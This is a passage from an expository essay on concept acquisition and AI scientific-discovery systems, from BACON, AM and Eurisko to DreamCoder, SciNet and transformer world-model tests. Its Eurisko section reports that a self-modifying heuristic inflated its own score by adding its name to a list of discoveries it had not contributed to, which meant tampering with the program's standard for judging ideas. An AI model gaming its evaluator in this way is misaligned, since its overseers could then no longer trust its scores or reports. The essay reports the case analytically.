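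Far fewer people accepted Fodor's later conclusions. In 1981 he argued that hardly any concept with a one-word name breaks down into simpler ones, so almost all of them are unlearned. Even *carburetor* would be innate, needing only the right experience to trigger it. He added that he was not convinced himself. By 2008 he denied that anyone can learn even the concept *green or triangular*, because a learner has to think of things as green or triangular to test a hypothesis about them.

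Fodor allowed that people might acquire a concept without learning it, for example through surgery or a blow to the head. A random mutation that inserts multiplication into a program's code would be acquisition of this sort, since nothing in the data led to it. But the program can then test multiplication against the data and keep it because it works. A system could add primitives to its language this way, a possibility that Fodor's account of learning leaves out.

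Rule and Piantadosi concede Fodor's point about what a system can express in theory. No Python program can make Python able to express something it could not express before. They doubt, however, that people have any theoretical expressive power left to gain. People have limited time and memory, so building new concepts out of old ones does change what they can express in practice.

The psychologist Susan Carey argues that children do gain new primitives, and her main case is number. On her account, a child first learns the counting words as an ordered list of placeholders without meanings. The child can also represent small sets of objects, but not a set of seventeen. The child matches the first few words to sets of the right size and notices that moving one word along the list is analogous to adding one object. Extending this to the rest of the list gives the child number concepts that neither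 the list nor the grasp of small sets could express. Carey calls this process Quinian bootstrapping.

Critics object that bootstrapping presupposes what it should explain. To extend the pattern past the first few number words, the child must assume it holds for every word on the list, which seems to require the idea of one more than any given number. The philosopher Georges Rey argues that children could express number concepts all along and that experience only makes the concepts available to them. Carey also does not say which analogies a child can draw. Researchers who worked out related proposals in detail start from a formal language whose primitives already define a large space of possible outcomes.

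I find the objection convincing against the claim that the child's theoretical range has grown. But Rey grants that bootstrapping may increase what he calls "functioning psychological expressive power", which is the kind a child needs to count the chairs in a room. Rule and Piantadosi consider his notion of innateness empty. If a concept counts as innate whenever a person could eventually come to use it, calling a concept innate rules nothing out.

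### Whether organisms escape the argument

The regress argument would apply only to machines if living things could do something that no algorithm can. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) claim in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that living things can. Their argument begins with affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an environment presents to an agent with goals. An engine block can drive a car, serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold wine bottles in its cylinders, weigh down papers, or crack coconuts on its corners. Nobody can list all its uses in advance, and its use as a paperweight does not imply that it can crack coconuts.

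A program, by contrast, works on objects, properties and operations someone has defined for it. Roli and colleagues compare these to LEGO bricks, which can be combined in an enormous number of ways, but only in ways the bricks permit, whereas a person with sticky tape and a cutter can make pieces no one had specified. They infer that only organisms can discover new affordances, and that algorithms cannot, whether they run on a computer or control a robot.

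The argument is weakest where it moves from "nobody can list the uses in advance" to "no algorithm can find them". A program does not need a list of possible results to find them. Nobody can list all the prime numbers, yet a short program can keep finding them for as long as it runs. Likewise, a mechanical simulation given the shape, weight and hardness of an engine block and a coconut could find that a corner of the block cracks the shell, even if no one had mentioned that use.

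Roli and colleagues accept that a program could find this use if it followed from properties and rules already in the code. They therefore need the stronger claim that no finite set of properties could yield all the uses that organisms discover. The engine block example does not establish this, because all of the block's uses seem to follow from ordinary physics.

Roli and colleagues also argue that things can matter to organisms, because organisms build and maintain themselves, whereas nothing matters to an algorithm. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) draws the same contrast. If this contrast is correct, it explains why a hungry person looks for a way to open a coconut, but it does not show that no computation could find one. Roli and colleagues add that no action of an AI agent arises from the history of its internal organization. A commenter in the online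 forum thread *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replies that a language model's weights are such a history, since they come from its training.

An experiment that Boden describes is harder to reconcile with their view. Researchers at the University of Sussex used a genetic algorithm to evolve electronic circuits that would oscillate, and ran the circuits in real hardware instead of simulating them. One circuit turned out to be a primitive radio receiver that picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor. Its behaviour depended partly on the order in which the switches had been set and on a soldering iron that someone had left plugged in. The algorithm exploited these properties even though the researchers had not thought of them, let alone listed them.

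Boden cites the case against critics who say that a program can never acquire a new kind of sensor because its designers decide what sorts of data can reach it. She doubts that anyone could repeat it on purpose, because so much of it was accidental. The circuit also had no concept of radio. It produced a signal that scored well, and the researchers supplied the concept when they investigated why.

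## How programs have added concepts to their own language

The Sussex circuit received radio signals without containing any symbol for radio. Since the 1970s, researchers have also built programs that write new concepts down as terms in a language the programs keep using and people can read. Some new terms are only shorthand for longer expressions, while others stand for something the old terms could not define. Giving up an old term is harder, and in 2026 researchers made a few proposals about what it would involve.

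### Hidden properties

BACON, a series of programs that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues developed from the late 1970s, looked for laws in tables of numbers. If two quantities rose together, BACON computed their ratio. If one rose while the other fell, it computed their product. It reported a law when a result stayed constant. BACON applied these rules repeatedly to the planets' distances from the Sun, D, and their orbital periods, P, and found that D³/P² is the same for every planet, which is Kepler's third law.

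These rules need numbers, but an experimenter may have only labels. Suppose BACON can connect any of three batteries to any of three wires and read the current. It knows the wires only as X, Y and Z and the batteries only as A, B and C. (The figures are invented, but the steps are BACON's.)

| | Wire X | Wire Y | Wire Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery A | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Battery B | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Battery C | 3 | 4.5 | 9 |

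BACON cannot divide a current by the label "X", so it gives each wire a hidden number equal to the wire's current with battery A (2 for X, 3 for Y and 6 for Z). Then it divides every current by the wire's number. For battery A the answer is always 1, simply because the wires' numbers were set to those currents. For battery B the answer is 2 with all three wires, and for battery C it is 1.5. These answers could have varied from wire to wire, so their constancy is a real finding. BACON then gives each battery a hidden number too (1, 2 and 1.5) and states that the current is the battery's number times the wire's number. This is Ohm's law, with the battery's number as its voltage and the wire's number as its conductance, the inverse of resistance.

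The hidden numbers can be used to predict new currents. If a fourth battery sends a current of 5 through wire X, the battery's number is 2.5, so it should send 7.5 through Y and 15 through Z. The numbers also save space, since 200 of them can replace a table of 10,000 currents for 100 batteries and 100 wires. But BACON could have stated the law without them, by saying that any wire carries twice as much current with battery B as with battery A. Conductance here is just the current that a wire carries with battery A, so it is a derived concept.

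Langley and colleagues also helped BACON by telling it which quantity to explain and which things to vary, and by arranging for every battery to be tested with every wire. David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in 1992 that BACON received only the relevant quantities, already in a convenient form, although finding these had been much of the original scientists' work.

### Concepts made by altering older ones

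Douglas Lenat's program AM, the subject of his 1976 Stanford thesis, started with about a hundred concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 heuristics, which are rules of thumb for proposing new concepts and judging how interesting they are. It had no data to explain. AM stored its concepts with short definitions in the programming language Lisp and made many new concepts by altering those definitions.

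AM arrived at numbers by altering the definition of equality for lists. Two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first items match and the rest of one list equals the rest of the other. AM dropped the condition about first items. The remaining definition relates any two lists that run out at the same point, such as (a, b, c) and (x, y, z), so it means "has the same length". AM then chose a standard list for each length, and these lists served as whole numbers. Later steps led to addition, multiplication and divisors. Using a heuristic for examining the extreme cases of an operation, AM looked at numbers with very few divisors, which include the primes. It later conjectured, but did not prove, that a number can be broken down into primes in only one way.

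AM dropped a condition, much as Kekulé did when he allowed chains of carbon atoms to close. But AM kept equality alongside the new relation, "has the same length", which it could define with the Lisp operations it already had. Getting from there to numbers was remarkable, but AM did so without giving up any of its existing concepts.

After a while AM's new concepts became dull. Lenat first blamed the heuristics, which suited sets better than numbers and which AM could not change. He and John Seely Brown gave a deeper reason in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984). Lisp is based on mathematical ideas such as functions and recursion, so a small change to a short Lisp definition of one mathematical concept often produced another. As AM moved away from its starting concepts, the definitions grew longer, and a random change was less likely to produce anything useful. This explanation implies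 that AM owed much of its early success to Lisp.

Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna, who examined Lenat's account in the same year, were more sceptical. They found discrepancies between his general description of the program and his details of how it worked. Some of the rules that led AM to numbers also looked too specific to count as general heuristics. If they were right, it is unclear how much of the discovery was AM's, and the explanation based on Lisp may be accounting for a result that came partly from hand-made rules.

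Lenat's next program, Eurisko, treated heuristics as concepts too, so it could alter them. At first, each heuristic was a long piece of Lisp code, and a random change nearly always ruined it. Eurisko needed a better representation to make progress, so Lenat himself designed a language that spread a heuristic over dozens of short entries for its conditions, actions and other properties. Changes to a single entry more often made sense.

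Lenat used Eurisko to design fleets for a war game, Traveller, and won a national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982. He credited himself with about 60% of the first win. Unlike AM, Eurisko changed its own heuristics, and this caused a problem. One new heuristic looked for valuable discoveries and added its own name to the list of discoverers, which raised its score although it had contributed nothing. In Wiggins's terms, the program had tampered with the information used by E, its standard for judging ideas. Lenat had to prevent Eurisko from changing some of the code.

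### New predicates in logic

A predicate is a term for a property or relation, such as *mother(x, y)*. Inductive logic programming systems learn logical rules about predicates from examples, and some can invent a predicate that nobody supplied.

Suppose a system has facts about mothers and fathers and must learn what a great-great-grandparent is. The relation goes four steps up the family tree, each through a mother or a father, so the system needs 2⁴ = 16 rules if it uses only the vocabulary it was given. If it invents a predicate p that means "mother or father of", which people would call *parent*, it needs only three rules, two to define p and one to define great-great-grandparent. CIGOL, a system that Stephen Muggleton and Wray Buntine described in 1988, asked its user to approve and name the predicates it invented.

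Anyone can eliminate *parent* by writing out the 16 rules, but some theories need extra predicates to have a finite set of axioms. Stephen Kleene proved a result of this kind in 1952, and William Craig and Robert Vaught strengthened it in 1958. Suppose a computer could list a theory's theorems one after another, and the theory is true only in infinite worlds. Then there is always a finite set of axioms that uses extra predicates and has exactly the same consequences in the theory's original vocabulary, even if the theory has no finite set of axioms in that vocabulary alone.

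The theory that there are infinitely many things is a simple example. With only "and", "not", "there is" and the sign for identity, one can say that there are at least two things, at least three things, and so on. Any finite selection from this list has a largest number, N, and a world of exactly N things makes the whole selection true. Logicians can prove that no cleverer finite set of sentences in that vocabulary would do better. Now add a predicate, "precedes", with three axioms:

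- Nothing precedes itself.
- If x precedes y and y precedes z, then x precedes z.
- Everything precedes something.

In a finite world, moving repeatedly from a thing to one it precedes would eventually lead back to a thing already visited. By the second axiom, that thing would precede itself, which the first axiom forbids. The three sentences therefore rule out every finite world and can replace an endless list of sentences.

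"Precedes" is not an abbreviation. If the old language can say only whether two things are the same or different, no expression in it can pick out which of them comes first. A learner that can hold only finitely many axioms really does gain something by inventing the predicate. (A defender of the regress argument would answer that the learner must have been able to write unused symbols all along.)

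The theorem does not give a program a way to find the right predicate, though. It also guarantees that adding the predicate preserves everything the old theory implied in its own vocabulary. Inventing a predicate in the logicians' sense adds a primitive without replacing one. Einstein's revision was different, because his theory contradicted w = u + v, which the Newtonian theory implied.

### A library that grows

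*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that adds to its own programming language as it solves problems. The system receives a set of tasks, each consisting of a few examples of what a program should do, and repeats a three-phase cycle.

While "awake", DreamCoder searches for a program ρ for each task x, preferring the one with the highest P(x | ρ) · P(ρ | L), where L is the current library of routines. The first factor measures how well the program accounts for the examples, and the second is larger for programs that are short when written with the library. A neural network predicts which routines are worth trying.

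In the abstraction phase of its "sleep", DreamCoder looks for code that several solutions have in common and adds it to the library as a new routine. It chooses routines that reduce the total length of the library plus the solutions, which is the description-length score L(T) + L(D|T) with the library as the theory. Shared code may be hidden at first. For instance, a program that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts one from every number may each contain its own loop. DreamCoder rewrites both in equivalent forms until they share the routine "do f to every item", which programmers call *map*. There were about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite the programs in this example, and Ellis and colleagues invented a compact way to store them so that the system could search them in minutes.

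In the dreaming phase, the network trains on past solutions and on new problems, which DreamCoder makes by running random programs from its library. These practice problems improve as the library improves.

DreamCoder can build new routines from ones it has already learned. In one run, it learned to filter a list, used that routine to find the largest number, used the result to build a routine for finding the nth largest, and finally sorted lists by finding the largest number, the second largest and so on. With the learned library, the sorting program took five function calls, and the system found it in under ten minutes. In the starting language, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it.

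DreamCoder was also given data from 60 physical laws and mathematical identities taken from revision sheets for American physics exams. Its starting language had arithmetic and a few general routines for handling lists, such as *map*, but nothing about vectors or forces. After eight cycles, the system had learned 93% of the laws and identities. It first built parts of vector algebra, including the sum of two vectors and the length of a vector. Later it built a general pattern for forces that weaken with the square of the distance, and used it for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law for electric charges.

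This reconstruction is impressive, but it leaves out much of what Newton did. Ellis and colleagues generated the numbers from laws that physicists already had, and each task supplied the quantities that its law relates. DreamCoder therefore did not have to work out which quantities were relevant, such as that gravity depends on mass and not on colour.

### What an abbreviation saves

Suppose a ten-symbol fragment of code appears once in each of eight programs. Written out every time, it takes 8 × 10 = 80 symbols. If the system gives it a one-symbol name, it needs ten symbols for the definition, one to attach the name and eight to use it, or 19 in all. In general, a fragment of k symbols that occurs n times takes nk symbols written out and k + n + 1 with a name. A ten-symbol fragment is worth naming only if it occurs at least twice, because naming it takes 12 symbols instead of 10 for one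 occurrence, but 13 instead of 20 for two.

The effect on search is much larger. A program that uses the fragment twice and has five other symbols is 25 symbols long without the name and seven with it. A language with 20 symbols has about 3 × 10³² strings of length 25. Adding the name makes 21 symbols, but there are only about 1.8 billion strings of length seven. Each new name adds one option at every step but can greatly reduce the number of steps. DreamCoder's network helps with the extra options by ruling out unlikely routines.

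None of these additions changes the primitives, the symbols the system starts with. As Ellis and colleagues note, DreamCoder could in principle have written the same programs in the starting language, since each name, like "moon", is short for its definition. If absolute time were a primitive, every routine about time that the system added would expand into a statement about absolute time. Compressing the library could make such statements very short but would never remove the assumption.

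Ellis and colleagues describe the physics run as, in effect, a "change of basis" from a language of list-processing to one of vectors and forces. This fairly describes how the system works afterwards, since it may hardly use the old symbols directly. But the starting symbols keep their original meanings, and the abstraction phase has no step for discarding one because it misdescribes the world. DreamCoder looks for code it has written repeatedly, but to revise a foundational concept, a program would also have to detect when its language fails.

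### Detecting that a language has failed

Olivieri and Hernández designed their test for this moment. They distinguish a deformation, which adjusts a law within its old language, from an extension, which adds something to the language. The ideal gas law, for example, needs only a deformation to correct it at higher densities. Their benchmark has six families of cases from physics, three of each kind. Each family has five cards, and each card has three to five candidate changes.

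The test goes beyond curve-fitting by checking whether a candidate is consistent across regimes. The program fits the candidate once to data from the old regime and once to data from the new one, then compares the two versions where the regimes overlap. Suppose the candidate is the Newtonian rule for adding speeds with an adjustable factor, w = a(u + v). The best value of a is about 0.99 for two speeds of 0.1c and about 0.61 for two speeds of 0.8c. For two speeds of 0.5c, one version predicts 0.99c and the other 0.61c, so the two versions contradict each other, though each works where it was fitted. Einstein's rule gives 0.8c whichever data the program starts from.

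Sheaf theory, the branch of mathematics behind the test, deals with when local descriptions can be glued into a single global one. Olivieri and Hernández turn failure to glue into one term of a score:

Obs = R_s + R_o + 1.5 R_t + 1.5 G + 2 C + 1.5 P + 0.25 K

The R terms measure errors in the source regime, the overlap and the target regime. G measures disagreement in the overlap, C measures broken constraints, and P measures failure to recover the old theory where it worked. K is a penalty for the change itself. The candidate with the lowest score is selected.

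The researchers set K by hand. Deformations typically have a penalty of 0.4 to 0.6, and the correct extensions about 1.5 to 1.7. After weighting, the penalty for an extension at 1.6 is 0.275 higher than for a deformation at 0.5, so the extension has to do better by more than that on the other terms. This stops the program from changing its language for a slightly better fit.

The constraints help the program even more. They have the largest weight in the score, and for the speeds they include a rule that combined speeds must stay below c. That limit was close to the core of what Einstein had to work out. A program given both the limit and the list of candidates only has to pick out the answer. The score could still be useful to a system that produced its own candidates, because the check for self-consistency does not depend on where a candidate came from.

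### Carrying old evidence into a new vocabulary

*Self-Revising Discovery Systems for Science* (Wang and Buehler, 2026) defines discovery as a change of vocabulary. A laboratory's filing system illustrates the idea. Each drawer holds one type of item, such as protein structures or formulas. The laboratory has a list of permitted operations for making one type of item from another, and every item carries a record of what it came from. Filling the drawers counts as retrieval or search, however clever the method, while discovery means changing the drawer labels, the permitted operations or the tests that an item has to pass.

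Such a change counts as verified only if it keeps the old evidence. Every old item must have a place in the new system, with its history intact, and no two items may be silently merged. Accepted evidence must remain accepted, and the new contents must pass the new system's own test. The laboratory may withdraw a model, however, as long as it records the withdrawal.

Wang and Buehler identify what a change added by first refiling the old items under the new labels, using only the permitted operations. The residual is whatever else the new drawers contain. For example, if the laboratory adds a drawer for a new kind of measurement that nobody can calculate from anything in the old drawers, refiling leaves that drawer empty, so its contents have to come from new work.

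Category theory can describe a change of vocabulary exactly. A category consists of objects and arrows between them that can be chained together. In the category S, the objects are the types of item and the arrows are the operations. A copresheaf, I: S → **Set**, assigns to each type A the set I(A) of items of that type, and to each operation from A to B a function from I(A) to I(B). A change of vocabulary is a functor, u: S → S′, which maps old types and operations to new ones and preserves how operations chain together.

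The refiled evidence is the left Kan extension of I along u, written Lan_u I. For a new type A′, it collects every old item that some operation leads to A′, and treats two results as the same only where the operations force it to. A comparison map, ρ̄, then sends the refiled items into the actual new contents, I′. The residual at A′ is

R(A′) = I′(A′) \ im(ρ̄_A′),

meaning everything in the new drawer that the map does not reach. If no operation leads from an old type to A′, then Lan_u I is empty there and the whole drawer is residual.

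The definition is looser than conceptual revision in one way and stricter in another. It is looser because a change counts as nontrivial if it adds a type or operation, or merely if it leaves a residual. Read literally, the second condition would admit a new measurement of an old kind, which Wang and Buehler elsewhere say falls short of discovery. The definition is stricter because old types and operations must normally survive as distinct items in the new system. A Newtonian record that two distant flashes happened at the same time, for example, fits Einstein's physics only if someone adds "for an observer on the platform". Wang and Buehler allow such recodings if the system records them, but the hard part was realizing that the Newtonian record needed an observer, and the definition assumes this is already known.

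### Proteins and fibres

Wang and Buehler's main demonstration concerns which parts of a protein move most. The target is the B-factor, a measure from X-ray crystallography of how blurred an atom's position is. It reflects motion, but also disorder and the packing of the crystal. The system models the protein as a network of springs, with a spring between any two residues (the protein's building blocks) within 10 ångströms of each other. It can then calculate how loosely each residue is held and how much each takes part in the slowest motion of the whole molecule.

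Two agents, both running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, work against each other. The Breaker picks proteins likely to expose faults in the current formula, and the Builder proposes changes to the formula. A gate refits the current and proposed formulas to the same evidence and accepts a change only if it reduces the description length. Over the whole run, it accepted 25 of 388 proposals.

| Round | New evidence | Residues so far | Change in formula length (bits) | Total saving (bits) | R² |
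|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | compact proteins | 122 | – | – | 0.48 |
| 1 | flexible ends | 263 | +39.1 | 9.0 | 0.68 |
| 2 | hinged proteins | 691 | −14.4 | 37.3 | 0.54 |
| 3 | a mixed set | 1,171 | −10.3 | 54.3 | 0.41 |

The final formula is B = α + βφψ, where φ is the looseness of a residue on a logarithmic scale and ψ is its share in the slowest motion. A residue has a high predicted B-factor if it is both loosely held and part of the large-scale movement. Wang and Buehler call the product "mode-conditioned compliance". The formula got shorter in the last two rounds while the evidence grew, so the system was not just adding terms.

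Each round added harder proteins, so the fall in R², the share of the variation that the formula accounts for, does not prove that the formula got worse. But the figures come from the evidence the system had accumulated, with no fixed set of proteins held back for testing, so they give little indication of how well the formula would do on new ones.

This is a modest example of a system changing its vocabulary. Looseness and the slowest motion were both available from the start, as Wang and Buehler say, and the new quantity is the product of the two after each is rescaled. They argue that the system's language changed because it admitted this product as a new type. But a different product had already appeared in round 1, and anyone can replace either one with its definition, so the new quantity is a derived concept, like DreamCoder's inverse-square pattern. The categorical analysis also came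 after the run, when the researchers built a schema for each round from the accepted formulas. During the run, the system used description length to decide which formulas to accept.

In the other demonstration, a system called CategoryScienceClaw, which runs on GPT-5.2, studied how a network of 12 fibres resists stretching. It compared a model based on the number of fibres with one based on their orientation and stiffness, using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters. The orientation model scored about 124 points better, and a straight line relating stress to strain fitted almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.99999.

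That margin cannot by itself show that fibre orientation matters, because neither the number of fibres nor their orientation varies within a single network. Physicists also have long-standing ways of describing fibre orientation. The reported residual includes the record of the AIC decision along with the new mechanical quantities, which shows how easily record-keeping can be counted as discovery. The system does keep its rejected model and its reasons on file, which would help anyone checking a more ambitious revision.

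Wang and Buehler's work is a preprint, and they present the fibre run as an example of auditable reasoning rather than empirical validation. They acknowledge that people currently build the schemas by "engineering choice" and list learning a schema from data as an open problem. In both demonstrations, then, the researchers supplied the starting vocabulary, the raw material for the new terms and the test for accepting them.

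Other researchers quickly questioned how much the residual can establish. *Auditing Discovery Claims* (2026) points out that the residual measures how many extra bits a revision needs, and does not show that the old vocabulary could not express the result. The protein formula's saving of 54.3 bits, for example, could come from a new term that is only shorthand for what the old vocabulary could already express. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that even a complete record of how a system reached a formula does not settle how confidently anyone should assert it.

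### Making the representation part of the task

Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) propose a broader kind of system in *Discovery Foundation Models*. They describe an ordinary AI task as Q = (P, R, G, T, V), where the problem P, representation R, goal G, tools T and evaluator V are all supplied in advance. A Discovery Foundation Model could change any of them. Yang and colleagues list seven abilities it would need, from finding a question worth asking to improving its methods from one investigation to the next.

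Constructing the representation is the ability closest to conceptual revision. A system might add a missing variable, as BACON did, remove a misleading one, or revise its list of what exists. Yang and colleagues sensibly treat it as a sign that such a change is needed when every available explanation requires special exceptions in the same place. They also recognize that this sign is hard to interpret, because a result that contradicts a theory may come from a faulty instrument, a hidden cause or a bad simulation. A system that rewrote its concepts after every surprise would soon have no useful ones left.

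Most of this is a specification, but Yang and colleagues offer one real case. GALILEO is a drug-discovery system that designs peptides (short chains of amino acids), has robots make them and uses laboratory results to revise its next designs. Over five rounds it changed its beliefs about biological targets, its choice of tests and its hypotheses about mechanisms. It also summarised the results in a reusable design rule, the "Amphiphilic Balance Grammar". *Amphiphilic* is a standard chemical term for molecules with one part that attracts water and another that attracts fat, so the rule appears, from its name, to be a new regularity about an existing concept. Yang and colleagues keep their general claim separate from this one case. They also use the paper to recruit partners for their own research programme.

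## What neural networks represent when they learn to predict

BACON could find a law only after someone had chosen which quantities to measure, and most later programs of its kind need the same help. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023), a review of the field, treats identifying these quantities as its core problem. Neural networks might avoid this problem. A network that learns to predict computes many latent variables, internal quantities that were not among its inputs. Some of them might describe the world better than the inputs did, and the network would then have reached a better concept as a by-product of prediction.

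### Angles as seen from the Sun

Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, built a network called SciNet to look for variables that describe a physical system. An encoder turns the observations, o, into a few numbers, r = E(o). A decoder then uses those numbers to answer a question, q, giving a = D(r, q). Because the decoder never receives the observations, any information it needs from them has to pass through r, which is called a bottleneck. For an object moving at constant speed, the observations might be 50 positions, but its speed and starting position are enough to predict its position at any later time.

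In one test, SciNet received 50 positions of a damped pendulum (one whose swings die away) and could use up to three numbers in its bottleneck. After training, one number tracked the damping, another tracked the spring constant, which governs how fast the pendulum swings, and the third stayed almost constant, so two were enough. The training also favored numbers that were independent of one another, which helps explain why each of the two matched a quantity from a physics textbook.

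Another test used the sky as Copernicus would have seen it. The researchers simulated 3,665 weekly observations covering his lifetime, with Earth and Mars circling the Sun at constant speed. SciNet received the directions of Mars and the Sun as seen from Earth in one week and had to predict both directions for up to 50 weeks ahead. The bottleneck held two numbers, and to get from one week to the next, SciNet could only add a constant to each:

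r(t + 1 week) = r(t) + b

Training determined the value of b, but the researchers chose the form of the rule. The trained network's typical error was below 0.4% of a full circle.

SciNet's hidden quantities had to change at a constant rate, so they could not include the direction of Mars as seen from Earth. That direction moves forward by about 5° a week when Mars is on the far side of the Sun and backward by about 2.5° a week when Mars is closest to Earth. The angles of the two planets as seen from the Sun, φ_E for Earth and φ_M for Mars, do grow steadily, by about 6.9° and 3.7° a week. Any weighted sum of them, such as 2φ_E + φ_M, also changes at a constant rate, and SciNet stored two such sums. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) describes a later network that also found such sums in the same setting, and notes that the original result assumed a constant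 rate of change.

The researchers, not SciNet, recognized the numbers as heliocentric. They knew φ_E and φ_M because they had simulated the orbits, so they plotted the numbers against these angles and concluded that SciNet had switched to a heliocentric representation.

This conclusion goes too far, because the same two angles also fit an Earth-centred system. The line from Earth to Mars is the sum of two arrows of fixed length, one from Earth to the Sun, which turns with φ_E, and one from the Sun to Mars, which turns with φ_M. An astronomer in Ptolemy's tradition could add them in reverse order. The Sun-to-Mars arrow would then be the radius of a large circle around the Earth, and the Earth-to-Sun arrow would carry Mars around a smaller circle centred on the end of that radius. Both systems predict the same directions, so SciNet's numbers don't settle whether the Earth or the Sun is at the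 centre, which is what Copernicus and Ptolemy's followers disagreed about.

SciNet also had an easier task than Copernicus. The Sun's direction from Earth is always φ_E plus half a turn, so one of the two inputs already increased at a steady rate, and only the direction of Mars needed converting. Like MuZero, the network had no earlier description to give up. It found better coordinates, much as one might replace x and y with a distance and an angle, but it did not revise its concepts.

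### Counting the variables in a video

In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) gave their networks video instead of angles, which was less help. They wanted to find a system's state variables, a set of numbers that describes its condition completely and without redundancy. Each frame contains 49,152 numbers (128 × 128 pixels in three colours), but a swinging pendulum has only two state variables, such as its angle and how fast the angle is changing. A single frame cannot show speed, so the network received two frames at a time and predicted the next two.

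The researchers trained a network with a wide bottleneck, because when they shrank the bottleneck, the predictions broke down long before it reached the right size. They then estimated how many dimensions the network's internal numbers filled. If the numbers, plotted as points, lie along a curve, doubling the distance from one point roughly doubles the number of neighbours within that distance. On a surface, that number quadruples, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of 2ᵈ. After estimating d, the researchers trained a second network to compress the wide set of numbers into d variables.

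A double pendulum, in which one arm hangs from the end of another, has four state variables: an angle and an angular velocity for each arm. The program estimated 4.7, according to the magazine Cosmos, and the senior researcher, Hod Lipson, considered that close enough. Chen and colleagues rounded their estimates to the nearest even number, in this case four, because positions and velocities come in pairs. The rounding is reasonable, but it uses physics that the program had not discovered. An elastic double pendulum came out at six, which is also correct. Nobody knows the correct number for videos of flames and a lava lamp, so the researchers could say only that the estimates came in a plausible order.

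The variables were hard to interpret, but they seem to hold roughly the same information as familiar ones, in a mixed form. State variables are not unique, and one can describe a pendulum by its kinetic and potential energy as well as by its angle and angular velocity. When Chen and colleagues trained a small network to convert the four unnamed variables for the double pendulum into familiar ones, it recovered the angle of each arm with an error of about 10°. Columbia Engineering (2022) described the work more dramatically, announcing that its roboticists had discovered "alternative physics", and IFLScience wrote in the caption to a plot of the variables that "we don't know what they represent".

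The four variables were useful even without names. In long forecasts, where each prediction becomes the input for the next, the double pendulum stayed recognizable longest when the predictions passed through these variables. In forecasts that passed through 64 or 8,192 numbers, the pendulum soon blurred or disappeared.

### Prediction, internal variable and applied concept

People may credit a network with a concept when it has any of these:

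- *Accurate prediction*: its outputs are right for new cases of the task it was trained on.
- *A usable internal variable*: it computes a quantity that people can read out and that its predictions depend on.
- *An applied concept*: it uses that quantity to solve problems of a different kind.

Prediction can be accurate without either of the others. The Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device of bronze gears, predicted eclipses and planetary positions, but as Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, it contained no understanding of gravity. SciNet has usable internal variables, since its decoder has nothing else to work with, but the angles it represents serve only one task. Isaac Newton's concept of gravitational force applied to falling apples as well as to planets, and a network with such a concept should be able to use it on a new problem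 after seeing only a few examples.

### A good predictor with no law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turned this last idea into a test. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each next position from the earlier ones. The model had 109 million adjustable weights and trained on 20 billion tokens, the units of data that a transformer processes. Its R² was above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen before. When it predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that nothing would move.

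In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a solar system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies, and it determines what happens next. If the transformer relied on the state, it should easily learn other quantities that depend on the state. The researchers made 100 small data sets, each with 100 examples of a simple function of the state, and retrained a copy of the transformer on each. They compared the copies' predictions for other orbits with those of an oracle, a simple model that received the true state. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

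They then retrained it to output the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as F = Gm₁m₂/r². For our own solar system, the transformer saw 1% of the true forces and predicted the rest poorly. For a larger set of simulated systems, the researchers ran a symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, on the transformer's predictions. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was

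F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

This formula does not contain the distance, so the pull on a planet would be the same near its star as far from it. The right-hand side always lies between 0.54 and 1, so the strongest pull would be less than twice the weakest. Another sample gave F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

The more cautious conclusion from these five formulas is that no stable law lay behind the transformer's predictions of force, not that it had learned five strange theories of gravity. Symbolic regression returns its best formula even when the numbers follow no simple law, and this one could build formulas only from addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals. The researchers also got a wrong formula when they repeated the test with pairs of bodies of similar mass, so the failure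 did not depend on the planets being much lighter than their stars.

Results for the board game Othello were more mixed. A transformer trained on records of games chose a legal next move 99.9% of the time. Researchers then retrained it on small data sets in which each board had an arbitrary label, and checked whether it gave the same answer for different sequences of moves that led to the same board. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70, but a transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71. When they retrained another type of network to reconstruct the board, it often got some pieces wrong but the list of legal moves right. Its original training had required it to track only enough of the board to find a legal move.

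But the transformer had learned something it could reuse. When the researchers trained it to identify which player had more pieces, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer with no Othello training. A network can therefore apply useful information to a new problem without having the full concept a person would use.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, but the prompt did not say that the ten numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, even though the models' training text covered physics and orbits. The test used only five solar systems, and newer models might do better.

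### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

A network that doesn't represent forces might still describe an orbit well in another way, such as with Kepler's ellipses. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of description, forces and ellipses, and asked which built-in assumptions lead a transformer to each.

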